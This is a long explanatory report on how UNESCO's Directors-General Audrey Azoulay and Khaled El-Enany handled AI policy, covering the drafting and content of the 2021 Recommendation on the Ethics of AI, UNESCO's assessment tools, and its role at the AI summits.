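# UNESCO's Directors-General on artificial intelligence: Audrey Azoulay and Khaled El-Enany

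## The office of Director-General and Azoulay's first steps on AI, 2017 to 2019

UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, is a UN agency based in Paris with 194 member states. Most people know it for its World Heritage Sites. Its elected head is called the Director-General, and two people have held the post since governments began to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Audrey Azoulay of France served from 15 November 2017 to 15 November 2025, when Khaled El-Enany of Egypt succeeded her. El-Enany had led the Egyptian Museum in Cairo and was a government minister from 2016 to 2022, according to ArtDependence's *Khaled El-Enany elected Director-General of UNESCO*.

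Neither Azoulay nor El-Enany is a technologist. UNESCO is a cultural agency, but it has also worked on the ethics of science since the 1990s. Its member states adopted declarations on the human genome in 1997, genetic data in 2003 and bioethics in 2005. On 23 November 2021 they adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence ("the Recommendation"), which is not legally binding. Azoulay started the work on the Recommendation, and El-Enany now has the job of getting governments to use it.

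### What a Director-General can and cannot do

Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the Executive Board, made up of 58 member states, nominates a candidate for Director-General. The General Conference, the meeting of all member states held every two years, then appoints the Director-General. A term lasts four years, and a Director-General may serve two. The real contest takes place in the Board, where Azoulay beat Hamad bin Abdulaziz Al-Kawari of Qatar by 30 votes to 28 in the fifth round in 2017. The General Conference endorsed the result on 10 November.

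The Director-General runs the staff, drafts the programme and budget, and puts proposals to the Board and the General Conference. He or she may attend all their meetings but cannot vote. In practice, the Director-General can also ask UNESCO's advisory committees for a study, appoint experts, call conferences and speak in public. He or she may also accept contributions from governments, companies and private individuals. Japan's government helped pay for the drafting of the Recommendation in this way.

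A Director-General cannot bind states. The General Conference adopts UNESCO's texts, and Article I of the constitution bars the organisation from intervening in matters that are essentially domestic. No one at UNESCO has authority over private companies either, so a Director-General who objects to what an AI developer is doing can do little more than say so and try to persuade governments to act.

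The texts come in two main kinds. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and binds only the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs a simple majority, and states do not ratify it. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working paper for the experts who drafted the AI text, gives the official definition of a recommendation, in which the General Conference "formulates principles and norms" and invites member states to apply them through whatever legislation or other steps they need. Under UNESCO's constitution, each state must submit a new recommendation to its competent authorities within a year and must report on what it has done about it, generally every four years. A government that ignores a recommendation must therefore explain itself in writing but faces no penalty. A recommendation is also addressed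 to every member state at once, whereas ratification of a convention can take years.

Membership is voluntary as well. A state leaves by notifying the Director-General, and its departure takes effect on 31 December of the following year. The United States announced its withdrawal in October 2017, during the election that Azoulay won, and left on 31 December 2018. It rejoined in July 2023, but gave notice again in 2025, and its second departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, was therefore not a member when UNESCO decided in 2019 to write a global text on AI, or when it adopted the text in 2021.

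### The risks Azoulay named

Before joining UNESCO, Azoulay worked at the CNC, France's national film centre, advised President François Hollande on culture and communications from 2014, and was minister of culture from February 2016 to May 2017. She took up AI within her first year at UNESCO.

Azoulay's first long statement on AI was an interview with Jasmina Šopova in the agency's magazine, the UNESCO Courier, titled *Making the most of artificial intelligence* (2018). Azoulay said AI could speed up work on health, education and the environment, but was "also a threat, because automation and digitization create new imbalances." It might disrupt the labour market, reduce diversity in the cultural industries and widen the gap between people who have the technology and people who do not. For example, teaching software could adapt lessons to each pupil, but most of the world could not afford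 it. She also spoke of privacy, algorithms that censor, and systems that had picked up prejudices from the ordinary human language used to train them.

In Beijing that July, five months before the United States left UNESCO, Azoulay added military and security uses and individual freedoms to the list. She said the ethics of AI needed a worldwide conversation, which "cannot happen without China," according to The Quint's *Unesco Director General seeks global debate on AI*.

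In December, Azoulay published an article in the UN Chronicle, a United Nations magazine (2018). She began by calling AI "humanity's new frontier" and wrote that it would lead to a new form of civilisation. She then asked whether people can act freely when machines anticipate and guide their desires, and who is accountable when a decision is fully automated. She also asked, "Can values be programmed, and by whom?" She offered few answers, but proposed separating the effects that societies already felt from the long-term ones and drawing up a plan to deal with both.

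In her Courier interview with Šopova, Azoulay remarked that machines were gaining a little more autonomy each day, and asked how far their autonomy and decision-making power should be allowed to go. This was milder than a warning about loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. A warning about the dangers "if humans lose control of the technology" does appear on the same pages, but the words are not hers and appear outside the interview, in a box about a book by a UNESCO advisory board.

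She dealt with the fear more directly in a talk in Paris on 7 May 2019, published in French as Azoulay's *(Re)Construire la confiance dans les technologies* (2019). She said that films and novels express our dread of being overtaken by our own creation, and recalled that the physicist Stephen Hawking had predicted that AI could destroy the world. She neither endorsed nor dismissed the prediction, but said that the systems already in use raised ethical questions to answer before anyone considered strong, self-aware AI: who is responsible when a driverless car kills someone or a diagnostic program makes a mistake, who chooses the values in an algorithm, and how to stop the powerful from using AI to oppress.

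This ordering reflected Azoulay's view of where the harm comes from. She argued that inequality, discrimination and abuse of power existed before AI and "are ours", and that the danger is that machines reproduce and amplify them. On this account, an AI is nothing more than the project it serves, under conditions set by the people who programmed it and with the data they supplied. That describes biased hiring software and state surveillance well. It fits less well when a system trained on data behaves in ways its makers did not choose and cannot foresee, which is where most worries about loss of control begin. UNESCO's own staff had noticed the difficulty. In their preliminary study of the same year, which went to member states in Azoulay's name, they wrote that nobody can fully predict the decisions of intelligent machines. Her speeches of the period did not develop the point.

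### The case for UNESCO

Azoulay stressed that if the main problems were questions of values, engineers could not settle them alone. The issues that AI raises "are not technological," she told a conference at UNESCO's headquarters on 4 March 2019; they "concern our own humanity." Electronic Design's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on artificial intelligence urge rights-based governance* (2019) includes this quotation and her claim that the time was "more than ripe" to define ethical principles. The summary in Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019) also reports her argument that data embody human choices, so the discussion about data should come before the systems spread through society.

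Azoulay argued that UNESCO was the "natural home" for the debate because AI was changing every field in its mandate, from schools to journalism. UNESCO also had more than twenty years of experience negotiating texts on bioethics, two standing committees of experts and, above all, a membership open to every country. Companies, academies and governments were producing their own ethical principles, and in the article for the United Nations she warned that without a global approach the result would be "a 'pick-and-choose' approach to ethics."

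Other organizations were also working on AI principles. At the March conference Angel Gurría, who then led the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described the principles that its expert group was already preparing. The Council of Europe, the European Commission and the engineers' association IEEE had guidelines finished or under way. Unlike these bodies, UNESCO could bring poorer countries into the debate, and Azoulay emphasized this. She wrote that Africa should help to develop AI from the start and not merely receive it. This was her best argument, though the United States' absence from UNESCO weakened any claim to be universal.

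One speaker at the conference complained that governments had come to prefer non-binding agreements, and objected that "we cannot rely on everyone to be good," according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence urges human-centred governance of AI*. Azoulay did not address that argument in her talk two months later. She said that UNESCO can adopt texts that commit its member states ("qui engagent ses Etats membres"), then announced that the text on AI would be a recommendation, which commits them less than the other kinds do.

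### From a study to a mandate

The formal work had begun in August 2018, when Azoulay requested a preliminary study on AI from UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a committee of independent experts. COMEST formed a working group that included three outside members. UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo relativo a la ética* (2019), the file that later went to the General Conference, contains the study and the Executive Board's reaction.

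COMEST looked first at UNESCO's own fields: education, science, culture, and communication and information. It asked, for instance, what happens to scientific explanation when a machine produces the result, and who earns the money when a machine helps make art. It then added peace, sustainability, gender equality and Africa's particular situation.

The Board discussed the study in April 2019 and thanked Azoulay for bringing the subject to UNESCO, though others had also helped to do so. COMEST had published a report on the ethics of robots in November 2017, the month she took office, and the Brazilian and Turkish delegations had organised a seminar on AI at UNESCO in June 2018. Azoulay turned this scattered interest into a proposal that governments could vote on in under a year.

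The Board agreed that a recommendation was the right form. Many of its members argued that such a text would go beyond stating principles and help states intervene where AI affected schools, culture or the media. They also argued that the reporting system would let states learn from one another. The Board's conditions were that UNESCO not duplicate the work of other UN bodies and that Azoulay survey that work and report back. Governments also wanted enough in-person meetings to negotiate the text themselves, with African countries and experts from developing countries taking part.

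While that process ran, UNESCO and the Chinese government held a conference on AI in education in Beijing from 16 to 18 May 2019. Fifty ministers and vice-ministers and about 500 other representatives attended from more than 100 member states. The participants issued the *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019), in which they affirmed that the development of AI should be "human-controlled and centred on people." They also declared that machines cannot displace teachers, though this was a hope rather than an established fact, and asked governments to protect teachers' rights and working conditions.

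The Beijing text is generally more favourable to AI than Azoulay's speeches were. The participants advised governments to consider integrating AI into curricula in depth and testing it across whole schools, although they conceded that systematic studies of its effects in education were lacking. The text is only advice to governments, but it also gave the Director-General new work. An office without power over states often grows through such requests from them, which in this case were for an online platform for open-source courses and tools, guidelines for education ministries, and help with training teachers.

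The General Conference made the decision on the larger text at its 40th session, in Paris from 12 to 27 November 2019. The draft resolution focused on human rights and the widening technological gap between countries, and did not mention loss of control. In the final version, 40 C/Resolution 37, the Conference called it "timely and relevant" for the agency to write a global standard on AI ethics, and chose a recommendation as its form, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). In the Courier interview sixteen months earlier, Azoulay had spoken of common principles only "if Member States so wish." The member states had now asked her for a draft by their next session, in 2021.

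## How the 2021 Recommendation was made and what it says

In March 2020, Azoulay appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions to write the draft. They worked online because of the pandemic, and on 15 May they issued UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020).

UNESCO held a worldwide consultation from June to August. It received more than 800 responses online, and about a thousand people joined regional meetings and workshops. Together these produced over 50,000 comments. Other UN agencies also sent a joint paper, described in UNSCEB's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*, but UNESCO itself led the group that wrote it. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, moderated the meeting on that paper, and her department supported the experts. The experts finished a revised text, UNESCO's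 *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), on 7 September.

Forty-eight governments then sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into the draft in early 2021. Delegates from 102 member states met online from 26 to 30 April and got through only a small part of it. The chairperson, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had asked them to raise only substantive amendments that mattered greatly to their countries. Even so, the extra consultations before the next session took more than 40 hours over 12 days and dealt with over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs, according to UNESCO's report of the talks. Delegates agreed on the full text at a second session, from 21 to 25 June. UNESCO's member states, then 193, adopted it on 23 November 2021.

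### What changed between the drafts

Paragraph 26, on when to use AI at all, became stricter during drafting. In September 2020 the experts asked that an AI method suit its purpose, respect the values in the text and rest on sound science. They also wanted a human to make the final decision in matters of life and death. By June 2021, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had extended the demand for a human decision to choices whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. It also had a new sentence ruling out AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The rapporteur of the talks, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, did not record who proposed the new sentence.

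The final text also weakened or dropped other provisions. In paragraph 85 of the September draft, the experts had asked states to "develop and implement an international legal framework" for cooperation on AI. The final text omits this request, along with a plan for UNESCO to publish an index comparing countries' policies. The experts had included sexual orientation and gender identity among the grounds on which nobody should be disadvantaged. After long argument, governments settled on a list that leaves both out and ends with "any other grounds." The experts had also warned that poorer countries were vulnerable to exploitation by large technology companies, but the final text refers only to abuse of market dominance, without naming who might commit it.

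Russia proposed the best-known addition, specifying that states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis." Several delegations thought this was already obvious but accepted it, and the words now appear at the end of the preamble.

When the talks turned to the duties of companies, delegates resisted softening the language much further, partly because the concession had made the text expressly voluntary. Earlier, Russia and Iran had wanted the paragraph on open data to mention domestic legislation, and a large majority had answered that a non-binding text did not need to. The Recommendation is probably firmer in places because governments could accept strong sentences that nobody could enforce against them.

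Russia and Iran also tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, but failed. Russia objected to UNESCO's two planned tools, the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Ramos defended the tools as normal support for members. Other delegations pointed out that the text already limited this help to "interested Member States," so UNESCO assesses only governments that want it to.

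### The adopted text

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the published edition, has a preamble and 141 numbered paragraphs. It begins with four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these more concrete:

- proportionality and doing no harm
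- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- governance that adapts and involves many parties

Most of the remaining text consists of requests to governments in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being.

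The clauses that people cite most often are scattered through the document.

| Subject | Paragraphs | What member states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | 26 | No use of AI systems for either purpose |
| Life-and-death decisions | 26, 36 | A human makes the final decision; as a rule, nobody cedes such decisions to AI |
| Human oversight | 35, 36 | A person or an existing legal entity is always responsible; people decide whether to cede control, and only in limited contexts |
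| Legal personality | 68 | AI systems should not have it |
| Environment | 18, 84, 86 | States and companies assess and reduce AI's carbon footprint and other environmental effects; no use of AI where the harm is disproportionate |
| Gender | 87–93 | Dedicated public funds, a gender action plan in digital policy, and incentives for women to enter the field |
| Monitoring | 131–134 | States evaluate their own policies on AI ethics, with help from UNESCO |

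Legal personality is the status that lets a company sign contracts, own property and be sued. Governments denied it to AI systems to stop anyone from shifting blame onto a machine. Japan's delegation commented that states should leave the question open, since there was no international consensus and it might matter later.

The monitoring paragraphs give states more freedom than the others. States should check their policies "credibly and transparently," but they choose how. Paragraph 134 lists an ethics commission or an observatory only as options they "may wish to consider." States would have to report to UNESCO even without these paragraphs, because the agency's constitution requires it.

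Paragraph 38, on transparency, gives a better idea of what acceptance involves. If a ministry uses software to help decide who receives a disability benefit, the government should make sure that applicants know an algorithm played a part, can learn the reasons for the decision, and can put their case to a named member of staff with the power to review and correct it. The same applies to private companies, so a government that took the paragraph seriously would need a law that also covered banks and employers. It would also need to pay for the reviewing staff and give them enough time and authority to overrule the software.

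The call for explainable algorithms also faces a technical obstacle. In May 2020 the experts wrote that many AI algorithms "are still not explainable" and that explanation could reduce accuracy. The adopted text keeps only a mention of "feasibility" in paragraph 70, while paragraph 40 says developers should commit to making their algorithms explainable. Governments thus asked for more than the experts had thought possible a year and a half earlier, without saying how developers would do it.

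### Azoulay's claims for the text

Azoulay presented the Recommendation in Paris on 25 November 2021. In a statement carried by UN News (2021), she called it "a major answer" to the world's need for rules on AI and "the first global normative framework." She added that states were responsible for applying it at their own level, and that UNESCO would help them and ask them to report regularly on their progress. UNESCO's press release credited her with having "launched an ambitious project" in 2018 to give the world an ethical framework for AI.

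The word "first" is fair if "global" means open to every country. The OECD had adopted its own AI principles in 2019, and the G20 group of large economies had drawn on them, but most of the world's governments belong to neither body. Global Partners Digital (GPD), which works on human rights in digital policy and followed the negotiations closely, also described the Recommendation as the first authoritative text on AI negotiated at the global level.

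The Recommendation is not fully global, because the United States, which was still outside UNESCO, attended the 2021 talks only as an observer and accepted none of the text, even voluntarily. China did back it. VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* called China's support significant, and on paper it was, because China's police use AI for surveillance on a very large scale.

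China could support paragraph 26 with little difficulty because governments defined neither "social scoring" nor "mass surveillance." A state can endorse the sentence against them and maintain that its own programmes are neither. News reports called the sentence a ban. According to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, Ramos defended it by saying that such technologies "are invasive" and infringe human rights, but she named no country or company. This was diplomatic, but it left unclear whether the sentence applied to any existing system.

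Azoulay acknowledged that states were responsible for applying the text. Paragraph 4 addresses the Recommendation to them, both as users of AI and as regulators, while offering companies and researchers "ethical guidance." A few clauses apply directly to businesses, such as those on environmental impact and safety research. Under paragraph 120, developers in countries with ethical standards for AI should also respect those standards when they export to countries without any.

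### Does agreement among 193 states carry weight?

Journalists at the presentation objected that nobody has to comply. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reported that UNESCO officials replied that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. This reply hardly addresses the lack of any obligation to comply.

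GPD had made a better case in April, in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021). The group argued that without a global treaty on AI, or any prospect of one soon, many governments would look to non-binding texts when they wrote their own laws. As a UN agency, UNESCO also gives its texts a legitimacy that a company's principles lack, so states would probably cite the Recommendation in other negotiations. Like Azoulay, GPD valued a forum open to every state, since the Council of Europe and the European Union, which were writing binding rules, are regional.

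This is a sound argument about how influence can work, but whether the influence follows depends on what governments do afterwards. The figure of 193 members also slightly overstates participation, since just over half joined the negotiations and a quarter commented in writing. The others may have been content with the draft or lacked the staff to follow it. Governments that did not help negotiate the text have less reason to feel bound by it.

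GPD objected mainly to using ethics as the foundation. It argued that human rights law already covers discrimination and privacy and is binding on states, and that a separate layer of "ethical values" could suggest that this law was inadequate and give governments a way around it. Some delegations shared the worry, and the chair of the expert group assured them that nobody intended to replace law with ethics. Delegates still insisted that human rights law come first, with ethics as guidance where technology moves fast. When GPD reviewed the final text in August, it acknowledged that the text was more clearly grounded in human rights and welcomed the clause on social scoring and mass surveillance.

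Two of GPD's other objections stood. The first was that terms such as "quality of life" and "just" societies were undefined, so each government could interpret them as it liked. The second was that the rule on life-and-death decisions was too narrow. GPD wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for someone's rights. Paragraph 26 partly meets this objection because it also covers decisions that are hard to reverse, which surely include a long prison sentence. Paragraph 38 in effect adds a right of review, though it doesn't use the word "right", which governments had also removed from the provisions on being told about algorithms. But a decision to refuse a visa or withdraw a benefit might not have to be made by a human at the outset, only be open to correction later.

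GPD also objected to the number of recommendations. The April draft contained about 100 detailed policy recommendations in no order of importance, giving human oversight no more prominence than advice to museums on using AI. The final text kept this breadth. That suits an agency whose members want very different things from it, but it gives a ministry with three people working on AI no guidance on where to start.

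### General-purpose models and loss of control

Governments adopted the Recommendation a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They deliberately avoided a fixed definition of AI, so today's general-purpose models clearly fall within the Recommendation's scope. Some clauses remain relevant. Under paragraph 127, users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a machine and to ask for a human instead. Paragraph 125 covers companion chatbots and the use of AI to exploit people's cognitive biases. In paragraph 99, states agreed to examine how AI affects the owners of works used to train it.

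The Recommendation's assessment method has aged less well. Paragraph 26 calls for an AI method suited to "a given legitimate aim," and paragraph 70 ties transparency to a system's intended use. This works for software that sorts job applications, but a general-purpose model has no single aim, and its developer cannot list everything customers will do with it. Paragraph 51 usefully calls for developers to test systems that pose potential risks to human rights before releasing them, but the Recommendation contains nothing specific on testing a model for dangerous abilities that nobody intended it to have.

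The Recommendation says very little about loss of control. Paragraph 64 comes closest, calling for research into safety risks and for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety." The experts' first version, from May 2020, went further and asked for continuous research into the risks of different approaches to "long-term AI," in order "to avoid catastrophic harms." The experts had removed both phrases by September, after the public consultation and before governments had commented, and gave no reason in the new draft.

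Under paragraph 36, the decision to cede control to an AI system always belongs to humans, who keep the ultimate responsibility. This settles who ought to decide but does not address whether people will be able to take control back. No paragraph requires that operators be able to interrupt or shut down a system, or deals with a system that evades correction. In May 2020 the experts wrote that people would sometimes "have to share control" with AI for the sake of efficacy, while in the adopted version people "choose to rely" on it. The new wording assumes that people will have a choice, which those who worry about loss of control doubt.

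## Azoulay from the release of ChatGPT to the end of her term, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 13 December, UNESCO held its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Prague and launched the two tools that member states had requested in the Recommendation: a readiness assessment for whole countries and an ethical impact assessment for individual AI systems. Both are voluntary, so their use depended on persuasion and donors' money.

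### The readiness assessment

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and infrastructure. Some questions call for a written judgement, such as whether the national AI strategy has a budget, or whether the government tells people when software makes decisions about them. Others need only a figure, such as the share of people with electricity, the number of AI patents per head, or the number of "Kaggle grandmasters", the top-ranked competitors on a data science website.

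An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment, supported by a national team from ministries, universities, companies and civil society. UNESCO trains the team and has its own staff on it. The team presents a draft at a workshop, and the country then receives a public report and a roadmap of the institutions and rules it should build or improve. UNESCO does not rank countries. A government can ask for another assessment later to measure its progress.

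Thailand was starting its AI readiness assessment in December 2024, according to Asia Education Review's *Thailand to Host UNESCO's 3rd Global AI Ethics Forum in 2025* (2024). It had finished by 26 June 2025, when TDRI, a Thai policy institute, published a summary, *Thailand AI Readiness Assessment Report 2025* (2025). The European Union funded the assessment. NECTEC, a state electronics and computing laboratory, led the work, and TDRI did much of the policy analysis. The assessment was less independent than the methodology suggests, because NECTEC's parent agency had written one of the ethics guidelines that the report describes.

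UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), which draws on consultations, surveys and interviews with more than 30 institutions, found that Thailand had a national AI strategy and several sets of guidelines but no law on AI. Its data protection act gave people no right to object to automated decisions, and public bodies did not have to disclose when they used AI to make such decisions. More than three years after Thailand accepted the Recommendation, an applicant refused a benefit by software would therefore lack the main protections in its paragraph 38. Only 0.5 percent of civil servants were technical staff, most government AI tools worked only in Central Thai, and there was no framework for testing or auditing AI systems.

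The roadmap includes a method for assessing high-risk systems, ethical rules for government purchasing, and AI ethics in the school curriculum. It also includes many measures that would fit any industrial strategy, such as raising research spending from 1.21 to 2.5 percent of GDP by 2030 and supplying data centres with green energy.

Reports from other countries contain the same mixture. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) described ministries in Chile that could not easily share data, and Senegalese farming tools that worked poorly in rural areas because their data came from French-speaking cities. In Kenya, 17 percent of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44 percent in towns. These findings are useful to governments, but many concern whether a country can use AI at all and give little information about whether it uses AI ethically.

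By June 2025 more than 70 countries were taking part, by UNESCO's count, including those with assessments still under way. Three donors funded most of the assessments. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, funded them in 15 countries, Japan in 24 and the European Commission in 18, for a total of 57 countries if none is counted twice.

### Did any laws change?

There is little independent evidence of UNESCO's influence. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said in a 2024 UN News interview, *How to develop ethical AI and avoid potential dangers*, that UNESCO's work "really helped us to develop critical thinking about AI" and about regulation. She hoped to send a bill to Congress that March, and the government sent it in May. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, so UNESCO was probably one influence among several. Etcheverry's praise in a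 UN interview also doesn't establish which clauses would have been different without UNESCO's work.

Thai Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra announced an AI Governance Practice Centre in June 2025, as The Nation reported in *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025). The roadmap recommends a national governance centre, but a Thai agency was already running something similar, so it is hard to tell whether the assessment led to the announcement.

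### The ethical impact assessment

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a questionnaire mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though developers can use it too. Officials first describe the system and consider whether AI is the right way to solve the problem. If the purpose is social scoring or mass surveillance, they should not proceed. They then go through the Recommendation's principles one by one and rate each possible harm by its severity, likelihood and duration, whom it would affect, and whether it could be remedied. The severity scale runs from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic."

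The questionnaire goes further on human oversight than the Recommendation, which does not require that operators be able to shut a system down. Officials have to name the people who can override the system and describe the extreme cases in which they would stop it immediately. They also record whether the model gains abilities from data it receives in use, and whether it can make decisions that the people in charge lack the expertise to criticise or override.

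That last point is close to what people who worry about loss of control have in mind, but a purchasing officer is badly placed to judge it. UNESCO acknowledges that buyers will often lack the information and suggests asking the supplier, who may have built the product on another company's model and know little more than the buyer. Even if the supplier confirms in writing that an override exists, that doesn't show whether it works.

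UNESCO and GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at a Chilean university, tested the questionnaire in Latin America. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, a case study written with help from AI, describes the results. Bogotá's city government assessed Chatico, its chatbot for residents. Five Peruvian public bodies assessed systems for farming, energy regulation, environmental certification and education, and the Paraguayan company Excelsis assessed a chatbot for its own data. Teams typically needed one or two half-day sessions.

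Participants said they had considered some questions for the first time, such as how Chatico handled residents' data. They also asked for plainer language and an interactive version, and UNESCO said it was revising the tool accordingly. The case study gives no example of a change to any of the AI systems.

### The call for a pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories, including Elon Musk, asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

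UNESCO responded on 30 March, according to CGTN (2023). "The world needs stronger ethical rules for artificial intelligence," Azoulay said in a statement carried by Fox News (*UN agency calls on governments to implement global ethical framework for AI*). She called this "the challenge of our time" and said that governments had endorsed the Recommendation and should now put it into national strategies and regulations. She neither supported nor opposed the pause.

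There is a case for that answer, because the pause depended on the goodwill of competing companies, which did not pause, whereas a law could have bound them. But a law based on the Recommendation would have barely addressed the training of more powerful models, which was the subject of the letter. UNESCO's claim in the same release that the Recommendation provides all the necessary safeguards was wrong on this point.

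UNESCO's staff later published a policy paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. ArtDependence's *Artificial Intelligence* described it as a procedure for dealing with risks at each stage of a project. In October 2023, Gabriela Ramos, who ran UNESCO's work on AI ethics, was a guest at the Internet Governance Forum's session *Generative AI systems facing UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation*, which was about applying the Recommendation to such models.

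### Schools

Azoulay was in a stronger position on education, where ministries are used to taking UNESCO's advice. Pupils had started using ChatGPT before most schools had decided how to handle it. When UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in 2023, fewer than one in ten had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI.

In September 2023 UNESCO published its *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research*. The guidance advised governments to protect pupils' data, train teachers and set a minimum age of 13 for using these tools in class. Azoulay said that generative AI could be a great opportunity but could also cause harm and prejudice, and that schools should not adopt it without public engagement and government safeguards. The guidance was more cautious than the Beijing Consensus of 2019. Its age limit required little change from OpenAI, whose terms already excluded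 children under 13.

UNESCO maintained this position for the rest of her term. At its Digital Learning Week in 2025, ministers again called for safety rules for learners and protection of teachers' rights, according to UN DESA's *UNESCO's Digital Learning Week 2025*. They also wanted AI to suit local languages and cultures.

### Eight companies in Slovenia

The second Global Forum took place in Kranj, Slovenia, on 5 and 6 February 2024. Digital ministers discussed national regulation, and sessions covered gender, the environment and transparency, according to UNESCO's *Promoting the Ethical Principles of the Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The forum made the news because Microsoft, Salesforce, Mastercard, Lenovo, LG AI Research, Telefónica, INNIT and GSMA, the association of mobile phone operators, signed a pledge to apply the Recommendation. Azoulay called on the rest of the industry to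 follow them.

The signatories promised to respect human rights when they design, buy, sell and use AI, to test systems before release, and to keep assessing the risks afterwards. UNESCO wrote in its press release, *AI Ethics*, that the agreement "compels" them to do so, which is too strong a word for a voluntary letter. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not sign. The pledge to test before release therefore hardly applied to the companies training the most powerful models, although one signatory, Microsoft, was a large investor in OpenAI.

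Microsoft and Telefónica also chaired UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI, which helped design the ethical impact assessment. Involving companies made sense because they know how the systems work, but it also meant that firms selling AI to governments helped shape the questions governments would ask them.

### The study of gender bias

A month after the forum, UNESCO published *Challenging Systematic Prejudices*, a study of gender bias in large language models that it carried out with IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. They measured which words the models associated with men's and women's names, had the models complete sentences about people of different genders, sexualities and cultures, and asked them to write stories.

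Llama 2 placed women in domestic roles four times as often as men. Men in the stories tended to get more varied and prestigious jobs, such as doctor or engineer, while women were often servants or cooks. When the researchers gave the models the opening "a gay person is", about 70 percent of Llama 2's completions and about 60 percent of GPT-2's were negative.

Azoulay said that so many people now used these tools that even small biases could increase inequality in the real world. She asked governments to regulate and companies to keep checking their models for bias. Her reasoning holds regardless of the study's exact figures, which are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-2, released in 2019, was already five years old when the study appeared, and developers have since replaced all three models several times. GPT-2 was also never trained to be a polite assistant, so even then its raw completions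 were a poor guide to what a ChatGPT user would have seen.

### At the AI summits

The first of the AI summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, dealt largely with the dangers of the most capable models, including loss of control. UNESCO attended, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* list of participants includes it with the OECD and the Council of Europe, but doesn't name a delegate. UNESCO is not on the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list, where the only multilateral organisations are the European Commission, the OECD and the United Nations itself.

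UNESCO was more visible at the Paris summit in February 2025, which had a broader agenda and was held in UNESCO's home city. It scheduled an official side event on ethics and governance for 11 February, according to Orbicom's *Unesco AI Action Summit* (2025). It also brought together ministers from eleven countries, including Peru, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, to compare their preparations for AI. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Participates in UNESCO Discussions on AI Readiness* (2025), which does not mention Azoulay, reports that the Philippine science secretary, Renato Solidum, described programmes that had trained over 49,000 people in data science and AI.

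These ministers came from countries that mostly buy AI from abroad, and few of them had been at Bletchley or Seoul. Azoulay had long argued that UNESCO could include countries that other forums left out, and here it did. The countries whose companies were building the most advanced systems negotiated the AI Action Summit's joint text in the main hall. That text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), acknowledges the Recommendation as one of several existing initiatives, which committed nobody to anything new. The United States and Britain declined to sign it.

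### Bangkok, and Ramos's part

Azoulay gave the opening keynote at the third Global Forum, in Bangkok, on 25 June 2025. She said UNESCO's mission was "to prepare the world for AI—and to prepare AI for the world." She also said that AI could bring health care to remote areas and raise farm yields, but might widen the gap between those who benefit and those left behind.

In the speech, as reported in The Nation's *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance* (2025), Azoulay mostly described what UNESCO had done. It had trained over 8,000 judges and other legal professionals, and Azoulay said that the Recommendation had influenced guidelines in Southeast Asia and inspired the African Union's AI strategy. She also announced a network of the national authorities that supervise AI, and another for civil society groups. The civil society network, called the Global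 CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy, was still active after her term and published its *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (2026) in September 2026.

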